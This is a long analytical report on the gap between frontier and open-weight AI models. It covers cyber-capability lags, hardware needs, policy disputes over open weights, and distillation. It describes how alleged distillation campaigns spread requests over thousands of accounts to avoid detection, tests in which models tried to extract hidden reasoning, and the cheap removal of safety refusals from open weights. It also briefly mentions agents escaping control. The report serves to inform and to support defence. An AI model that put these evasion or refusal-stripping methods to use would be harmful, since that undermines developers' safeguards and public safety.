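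A year later, the same team and two more colleagues found that the answer depends on how we measure capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a measure has an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%, the gap between the leader and the meek builder eventually closes. If a measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than log log C, where C is compute, provided that its growth is reasonably regular).

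For agents, one natural measure without a limit is the length of the task they can complete. Suppose that a task consists of n independent steps, that the agent fails each step with probability ε, and that a single failure ruins the task. The longest task it can complete with probability q has

n ≈ −ln(q) / ε

steps. An agent that fails one step in 500 can complete a task of about 350 steps half the time. One that fails one step in 1,000 can manage about 690. If both then become ten times as reliable, the difference in their failure rates shrinks from 0.1 percentage points to 0.01, but the difference in task length grows from about 350 steps to about 3,500. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so the formula is only a rough guide.

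Fogelson and colleagues apply the idea to measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Fogelson and colleagues assume that this length doubles every seven months at the frontier and that a meek builder starts level with GPT-4 in March 2023. Under their formula, the leader's advantage on tasks that take a person an hour peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls below 3 points by 2033. By then, the meek builder's model would handle tasks of about 67 hours and the leader's about 14,000 hours. They describe these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

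In the same calculation, the meek builder follows the leader's path at about 55% of the leader's speed, so it takes nine years to get where the leader was after five. The delay in years keeps growing even where the gap in test scores closes.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model only six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. The companies that train such models can increase their budgets and learn from the leaders' methods and outputs. The short lag is therefore good evidence of what people can get by downloading a model, but weak evidence of what they could train themselves for $1,000.

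Rising frontier spending is also consistent with the argument, which assumes that the leader's spending grows exponentially. But it suggests that leading companies expect customers to keep paying for improvements. They might be right about long software projects, but for translation, a cheap model may soon be good enough for almost everyone.

### When a lead protects people

Some dangers depend on whether a model has reached a fixed level of ability. If a model can reliably guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a pathogen, the existence of a far better model elsewhere does little to reduce the danger. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one. The access effect determines this kind of danger, so the relevant number is how many people and organisations have a model above the threshold.

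The leaders' advantage still gives others time to prepare for such a danger, if the leaders look for it in their own models and warn them. A government could use that time to control laboratory equipment or require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. It could also restrict access to chips, but Fogelson and colleagues point out that this would only delay a rival from reaching a fixed threshold, as long as the rival's chips and methods keep improving, however slowly.

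Other dangers depend on the attacker's strength relative to the defender's. A hacker with last year's best model may achieve little against a company that has used this year's model to find and fix the flaws in its software. The defender can also run many more copies of its model. In this case the performance effect helps to protect people, and a thousand weak attackers may be less dangerous than one whose model is nearly as good as the leader's.

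This protection works only if someone uses the stronger model for defence and deploys the results in time. Pilz and colleagues note that defensive systems may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a human. Fixes also take time to install. If open-weight models are six months behind the stronger model and a hospital takes a year to update its systems, attackers have six months to exploit flaws that defenders already know about.

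The distinction matters for the services-based strategy because Drexler's defensive services rely on having far more resources than any attacker. That advantage could work well against hacking but would offer much less protection from a pathogen. For threats like pathogens, the strategy would have to keep people from getting or using the dangerous capability.

The same question arises for agents that escape their builders' control. If well-behaved agents can contain them, having many well-behaved agents helps, and spreading capability widely might even make people safer. But if a single uncontrolled agent above some level of capability is enough to cause a catastrophe, safety depends on the least careful builder who can reach that level, and each fall in cost adds more people who might be that builder.

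## What do open-weight releases give to those who cannot train a model?

A builder who can't afford to train a model can download an open-weight one, then run it, train it further and share copies without asking the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that a private copy sends no data back to the developer, who can't later change it or switch it off.

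Companies already build products on open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a US congressional report for which three American companies explained why they use Chinese open-weight models. One of them, Anysphere, had built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Governments also back projects that build on open-weight models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they build their models, 19 start from an open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both, so more than half depend at least partly on weights that someone else published.

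### What a download leaves out

Open-weight models are often called open source, but Brookings reserves that term for models whose developers also disclose the training code and information about the training data. Chinese developers usually keep both private, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Someone who downloads such a model can alter it but can't repeat the training run or reliably find out what data it was trained on.

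A downloaded model may also come with legal limits. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that open weights don't necessarily bring unrestricted rights to modify and redistribute a model. These limits matter much less to an anonymous fraudster than to a company like Airbnb, which can be sued.

The file also does not include a computer to run it on or any later improvements. If the developer fixes a flaw, only people who download the new version get the fix.

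Nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it, as even the strongest supporters of open weights accept. Suppose that a developer discovers, a week after publishing a model, that it gives dangerously effective advice on making a pathogen. If the model were closed, the developer could block such requests the same day, ban the accounts that made them, or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer can delete the file from its own website, but any of the thousands of people who already have a copy can post it again or train it further to remove its refusals.

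### How far behind are the best open models?

To measure the lag of an open model, take its release date, D, and its score on some test. Then find the earliest date, T, on which a closed model scored at least as well:

lag = D − T

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this rule to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026. That matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A lag of a few months can therefore go with a large difference in ability if the frontier has just moved.

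The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's own scale, combines many benchmarks into one number. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points. In May 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated the estimate to an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points since January.

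An extra month is too little to show that open models are falling further behind, because the scores are imprecise. In Epoch AI's table for the May update, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159. Four months may also understate the lag. In the same table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months before K2.6 came out, and Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2, came out more than five months after GPT-5 had scored 150.

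The lag on hacking skills seems to be longer, at least on long tasks. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested complete attacks on simulated networks. The one it reports in most detail has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. On this attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the long attack it did worse than a seven-month-old model that hadn't led the field even when it was new.

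AISI summarised the lag of open-weight models as four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's October 2026 figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills.

These figures differ partly because they cover different skills. A general index averages over subjects where open models may nearly match closed ones and subjects where they are well behind. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months. Task length matters too, judging by AISI's two results for GLM-5.2, though AISI treats results from its simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

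Timing may explain some of the rest. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. The open models in AISI's study had caught up with closed models from before those jumps, and the lag will keep growing until open models match the newer ones. AISI warned that its result didn't predict how soon that would happen.

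The most recent figures fall in the same range. On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

### What a lag in months misses

For someone building an agent, the most important omission is how well a model sustains a long task. On AISI's long attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. An inability to sustain long plans would limit almost any general agent, while a lack of hacking skill would matter mainly to hackers.

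Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reported that the testing company Vals tested how well AI models could break into two simulated company networks. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol that only approved customers can use met 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21.

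The lags also start from the day a closed model is released, which leaves out the time when only the developer's staff could use it. Insiders may therefore be ahead of the public by much more than any of these lags.

An agent needs only a model that is good enough for its task, even if better ones exist. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with the web browser Firefox. When programmers repair a security flaw, the repair can become public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to identify the flaw. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 identified flaws this way for six Firefox releases and produced working attacks for about $1,000 each.

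Open models have also become more useful for ordinary work. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claimed in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had done economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which caused a stir in early 2025. But they judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that customers had been paying Anthropic for.

### Which models can run at home?

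A model needs enough memory to hold its weights. If it has P parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and stores each in b bits, the memory in bytes is

M = P × b / 8

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Govrin, in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, called it the largest open-weight model ever released. Google's Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, has about 31 billion parameters. The table compares both models with a top gaming graphics card, assuming the card has 32 gigabytes (GB) of memory.

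| Bits per parameter | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 | 32 GB cards needed to hold K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 62 GB | 5,600 GB | 175 |
| 8 | 31 GB | 2,800 GB | 88 |
| 4 | 15.5 GB | 1,400 GB | 44 |

With its weights stored at 4 bits each, Gemma fits on one card and leaves about half the memory free for the text it is working on. K3 would need 44 such cards for its weights alone, or ten specialised data-centre chips with 141 GB of memory each. Storing weights in fewer bits saves memory, but using too few makes the model worse.

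Very large models often use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network is active for each token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the storage, because the next token may need a different part. A hobbyist could keep most of the weights on a disk and load them as needed, but the model would then run so slowly that an agent making hundreds of calls to it would be of little use.

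Small models improve quickly, however. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. Its list of work on open models had no newer estimate as of the end of October 2026. The finding predates most of the recent progress on long agent tasks, so the same delay may not apply to an agent that has to work unattended for hours. If it does, a hobbyist who uses only her own computer is perhaps nine months further behind than someone who can run the largest open models.

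### Renting a model that anyone can download

Most people who want to use K3 will rent it. They can pay a hosting company per token, or rent the machines and load their own copy of the weights. Companies that host open models include Amazon, Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

For a single agent, paying a host per token is usually far cheaper than renting chips to run the model. At an assumed $3 an hour for each data-centre chip, the ten chips needed to hold K3 would cost $720 a day, and one agent would leave them idle most of the time. A host can serve many customers from the same machines and spread the cost among them.

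Open-weight models can be much cheaper to use than closed ones. AISI estimated from advertised prices that one of its long attacks, with a budget of 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek did not get as far, but the price of one attempt with Opus would pay for about seventy with DeepSeek.

Renting an open model gives a customer less independence than downloading it, because the host can monitor what customers do and close their accounts. But a customer banned by one host can rent the same model from another, whereas only the owner of a closed model, or a company the owner has approved, can sell access to it.

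Uren reports that in August 2026, open-weight models received 60% of the tokens in American requests through OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to various models. Most of these open-weight models were Chinese. The figures cover only one company, whose customers may be unusually keen to save money, and they exclude models run on private machines.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

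In July 2026, much of the technology industry signed a letter defending open weights in response to reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter and lists its signatories, who include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

The letter argues that open weights let hospitals, universities and small companies use advanced AI without training it or paying frontier prices. Customers can also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The letter concedes that developers can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that closed models aren't inherently safe, since intruders can breach them and outsiders can't see how they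 fail. If a few companies hold all the advanced models, each of them is a single point of failure.

Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted instead to keep powerful chips out of China, stop companies from copying closed models by distillation on an industrial scale, and require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree to them.

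Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with cheap open ones, and many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products that become more valuable when models are free. They disagree about less than the publicity suggested, since Amodei endorsed much of the letter's position on access, competition and customers' control.

He rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears the opposite in biology, where turning a virus into a weapon could be much quicker than developing and distributing a vaccine. In computer security the evidence is mixed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, took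 this as a sign of how well open models can protect people. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thought Delangue was overstating it, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Lee's Firefox test, in which the attacks worked because the fixes hadn't yet reached users, supports Papadatos on this point.

The case for open weights also rests on personal freedom, which a comparison of attackers and defenders leaves out. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that users truly own a model only if its weights are open. Otherwise, a company lends it to them on terms it can change. If people come to do most of their thinking, writing and work with AI, those terms could restrict what journalists investigate or dissidents write. The essay accepts that open weights also leave no gatekeeper who could stop a criminal.

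Some proposals try to keep most of the benefits of open release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would let developers release models in tiers, with more openness for models they have shown to be safe. The Manhattan Institute proposes exempting American developers from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, provided that each model first passes independent risk tests. Both plans depend on tests that find dangerous capabilities before release, because a mistaken release cannot be undone.

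### Are the leading developers still releasing?

Chinese companies released most of the strongest open models of 2026, so the supply of these models depends heavily on a few firms and on one government. Some firms had already begun to restrict access. In May 2026 daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up* reported that Alibaba was increasingly offering models only through its own service, and that Moonshot and Mistral, a French developer, had added restrictions to their licences.

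On 1 October 2026, *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicted that China's most powerful models would probably not remain free to download. Two weeks later, the Chinese government proposed export licences for the weights of its most advanced models, including those with at least 2 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3. Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, describes the draft as a possible turn away from Beijing's long support for open weights. Chilukuri, who also co-wrote the index of government projects, is concerned with AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it relies on. A government that builds on a Chinese model could keep the version it has but might never get the next one.

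Developers are still releasing open-weight models. GLM-5.3 was available to download in late October, and Raschka's December comparison includes new open models from Moonshot and Amazon. China's draft export rules exempt weights that are already public and would offer easier procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to release large models before the rules become final. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply, without doing so now.

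If every developer stopped publishing weights, open models would fall further behind the frontier each month. But K3 and GLM-5.3 would remain available to anyone with a copy, and more people could afford to run them as chips get cheaper.

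## How does distillation move agent skills from frontier models into smaller ones?

A builder can use distillation to teach a small open-weight model to act as an agent. The small model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger model (the teacher), which the builder may rent rather than own.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Black Forest Labs distilled its best image generator into smaller open-weight versions, the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3, and OpenAI offers customers tools for making custom versions of its models (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2026). Disputes arise when a developer copies another company's model against that company's terms.

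### How the student learns

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If the developer can see all of the teacher's probabilities, training can push the student's towards them. Let x be the prompt and y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the answer. The training loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

loss = average over n of D( p_T(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ‖ p_S(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) )

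where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the token in position n. D measures how far apart they are. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up p_T · ln(p_T / p_S) over all possible tokens and equals zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

Suppose the teacher is writing to a landlord and gives the next word a 70% chance of being "refund", 20% "return" and 10% "repay", while the student gives them 40%, 20% and 40%. D is then about 0.25. Training raises the student's probability for "refund", lowers it for "repay", and leaves "return" alone because it already matches the teacher's.

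Customers of a closed model normally see only the text. They can still train a student to predict it, using

loss = −Σ ln p_S(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

If the teacher happened to write "refund", this training makes both other words less likely, even though the student's probability for "return" was correct. These errors average out over enough examples, so training on text alone works, but each token carries less information. TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used this method in January 2025. DeepSeek's large reasoning model R1 wrote about 800,000 worked solutions, which the company used to fine-tune existing models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

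A student trained this way sees only the situations that the teacher encountered. If it makes a mistake early in a long task, it may reach a situation the teacher never encountered and have no example to follow. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes a remedy in which the student makes its own attempt and the teacher scores every token of it. The loss is again a KL divergence, but with the student's and teacher's probabilities swapped. The developer therefore needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, which are easy to get from an open-weight model but usually unavailable from a closed one.

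Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts but doesn't require a teacher. The student tries a task many times, a program checks each result (for example, by running tests on the student's code), and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. If the student never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce, but distillation can make it good enough to succeed sometimes. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, this preparation is now the main use of distilled data, and the large gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows.

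### Why records of whole tasks teach more than answers

*Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of calculating how much $100 invested in Apple stock in 2010 would have been worth by 2020. A small model trained on a larger model's written reasoning has to memorise the share prices and do the arithmetic itself, and small models are bad at both. If it is instead trained on a record of the larger model looking up the prices and running a short program, it can learn a procedure that works for other companies and years. Such records can also show how to recover when a search finds nothing or a program crashes.

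Each step of a record consists of a thought r, an action a and an observation o, which is whatever the tool sends back. The loss becomes

loss = −Σ ln p_S(rₜ, aₜ | x, all steps before t)

The student uses the observations to predict the next step, but it doesn't learn to write them, because the real tools supply them when it runs.

Kang and colleagues used an open-weight teacher with 32 billion parameters and students with 0.5 to 7 billion. The teacher attempted 2,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 questions that required combining facts, once each, and the researchers discarded its failed attempts. They ran the experiments on four data-centre chips. Averaged over eight tests, each of the three smallest students roughly matched or outperformed a student of the next size up that had learned only from written reasoning. However, all the tasks were short, and the agents could take at most five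 steps.

A small student model may not be able to use tools the way a large model does, so training it only to imitate one can be too rigid. *MENTOR* (2025) lets students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters explore, and uses the behaviour of a 235-billion-parameter teacher to guide their rewards. These students handled tools that were not in their training better than students that only imitated the teacher.

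The owners of the best closed models hide most of the reasoning that their models write out before they act. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (November 2026) tested whether a student model needs to see this reasoning to learn from a teacher. They trained the student only on the teacher's actions, leaving its reasoning section empty and penalising it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. When they turned its reasoning back on, the student reasoned in its own style but acted more like the teacher.

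The main student was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. On AppWorld, a test of tasks in everyday apps, it originally succeeded 7% of the time. Learning from the actions of a 27-billion-parameter open model raised that to 18%, and adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. The student reached 48% when it learned from OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna, using only that model's visible outputs and the summaries OpenAI provides. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, the student improved from 3% to 28%.

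Qwen3-4B got most of its agent skill from a model that its trainers could only rent. It needs 8 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, so it would fit on a gaming card with room to spare. It still fails more than half the AppWorld tasks and nearly three-quarters of the software tasks, which makes it a poor choice for unattended work.

### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic made the same accusation against Alibaba, linking it to almost 25,000 more accounts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank.

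| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censored versions of political replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agents that write code, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

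Much of this traffic came through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through technical records and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It caught MiniMax in the middle of a campaign. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

The US government made similar accusations. In April, a White House memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a more detailed advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They claimed that distillation is "the critical core" of how these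 companies develop AI, and that the Chinese government probably knows about it. They also claimed that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

China rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "technological self-reliance", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. In *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, Shepard (2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, and that none of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment. Moonshot had already denied in July that Kimi K3 was a product of distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

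China's commerce ministry said in July that the accusations had no factual or legal basis, and that American companies distil Chinese models too. American companies also copy from one another. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination in a lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

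### How strong is the evidence?

The accusers have obvious interests. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for those restrictions, because people unaware of the campaigns would take Chinese progress as proof that the restrictions don't work. The US government is trying to defend the same restrictions. SCSP, which also wants to protect the American lead, warns that the counts of exchanges are the providers' own allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

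The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and trained R1 and V3 on outputs from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. The twelve include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, so DeepSeek could not have used either to make the original R1. DeepSeek did release later versions of both R1 and V3, including V3.2 in December 2025, and the agencies may have merged several versions into one entry. But that still wouldn't explain how DeepSeek used the two models before they were released. The error doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

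The best independent evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and The Straits Times published its findings in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents, then used the plans to train a smaller model to coordinate agents.

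The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* found similar work in papers from 2024 to 2026, some of it by researchers connected to the Chinese military. Some of the papers discuss how to avoid detection.

These publications show that the practice is common in China and extends to agents. They provide much less information about the alleged secret campaigns, which would be more than a thousand times larger than the Shanghai project. Reuters also found that, in official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation to spread cheap AI through industry but does not tell companies to copy American models.

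### What distillation saves

The data can be very cheap. If we assume that each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February count would have cost $480,000. Records of long agent tasks would cost more because the model rereads so much text, but even ten times $480,000 would be small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can pay for an expensive answer once and use it repeatedly.

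Without a teacher model, the developer would have to pay experts to write examples or use far more computing power to find successful behaviour by trial and error. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, China has plenty of experts who could write these examples, but its companies probably prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and less trouble than managing people.

These savings can also make published training costs misleading. The NSA, CISA and FBI object to the widely quoted $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's training because it leaves out the cost of data taken from American models. A builder repeating the result for $5.6 million would need the same data or another teacher model.

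Distillation still requires a capable student model and computers to train it on. According to Reuters, it can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on distillation too much could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A student can overtake its teacher through reinforcement learning, but that requires more computing power and reliable ways to check the student's work.

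It is harder to establish how much the savings matter to China's leading companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* discusses an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, but the Institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. The remaining gap would roughly match the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI measured.

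The match is weak evidence, because anything else that helped Chinese companies catch up would also shorten the lag. The estimate relies partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that such evidence is scarce. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

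The answer may also differ by company. Anthropic's count for DeepSeek is less than a fifth of the number of solutions that DeepSeek generated with R1 to train its own small student models. The counts for MiniMax and Alibaba are far larger, and the activity counted focused on agents. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argued that Claude had become a more valuable teacher because no other model quite matched its all-round ability as an agent, but predicted that this advantage would fade within months as other models improved.

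### Does hidden reasoning matter?

Companies hide their models' reasoning partly because it might teach a student model more than the answer does. OpenAI tested this for hacking skills and published the results in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November 2026. The worry was that a student might learn to attack computers from harmless-looking material, since the skills people use to find and fix flaws can also be used to find and exploit them. Such a student may not inherit the teacher's refusals.

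OpenAI trained copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive security. One version of the training data contained the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that users normally see. The other contained the teacher's exact reasoning.

After fine-tuning, the students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on security tests than those trained only on the summaries. OpenAI then trained the students further with reinforcement learning. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the exact-reasoning students then led only with the most computing power tested per answer. With less, the summary students did better.

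OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning may limit the spread of hacking skills. The results support this for a well-funded attacker who can let the model think for a long time. For someone with a small budget, training on the visible material worked better in the end. Kopiczko and colleagues' student model also learned a good deal from visible material alone. OpenAI's study was internal and the company has a commercial reason to protect its models, but the results are more believable because they partly undercut its own argument.

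### Can companies stop it?

OpenAI trains its models not to reveal their reasoning and uses other programs to check requests and outputs for attempts to extract it. It also looks for groups of accounts that seem to be working together. It has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace rose sharply in the summer of 2026, according to ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

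To test the new safeguards, OpenAI had six models try to extract the hidden reasoning, adapting their attacks as they went. When they targeted reasoning from an earlier request, their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against the new GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and human attackers may find methods that the six models missed.

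Anthropic said in October that, on early evidence, its new safeguards had cut the data that unauthorised distillers collect from Claude by 90% to 99%. Some support for this comes from China. unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾 研究：對中國影響比想像中大 研究員指取數據或需試 10 次* (2026) describes a since-deleted article in the technology outlet 36Kr, in which a researcher at a large Chinese company said that getting usable data might now take ten attempts instead of one. Someone else in the industry thought the safeguards might hurt Chinese developers more than the chip restrictions. Both sources are anonymous, but they have less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate how well its defences work.

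Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, and some of what they want is hard to hide. ChinaTalk points out that an agent's actions must be visible to the customer when its tools run on the customer's computer. A coding agent must send the command that edits a file or runs a test, so a competitor can record those commands, check that the resulting code works, and train a student model on them. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and student models improved greatly after training on the reconstructions.

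The security agencies also recommend slightly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make the data less useful. The provider must identify distillers correctly, since a mistake would give a paying customer worse answers. Detection works best against large campaigns. Anthropic says that a single request can look innocent, but the pattern becomes clear when tens of thousands of similar requests arrive from hundreds of accounts. A hobbyist who needed only 3,000 examples, as Kang and colleagues did, would produce much less of a pattern.

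She may not need a closed model as the teacher. If she runs a strong open-weight model, on her own machines or rented ones, she can record its full reasoning, its actions and its exact probabilities without needing an account that its developer could close. That teacher would be some months behind the best closed models, but still far ahead of any student model that fits on her own graphics card.

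## How cheaply can safety training be removed, and can it be made to last?

Most open-weight models will refuse to help someone make a poison or break into a bank's computers. Developers train those refusals into the model, and anyone who has the weights can train them out. In published tests on open-weight models, removing them has cost between nothing and about $200.

### Why refusals are fragile

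A language model learns most of what it knows in pre-training, from trillions of tokens of text, some of it about viruses, explosives and hacking. Safety training comes later and is much smaller. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the safety training of the Meta models that many early experiments used. Meta first fine-tuned the models on hostile requests paired with safe answers. It then trained a separate model to score answers for safety, and rewarded the main model for high scores. Finally, it added a reminder to be safe and responsible to the model's prompts, and trained the model to answer the same way without the reminder.

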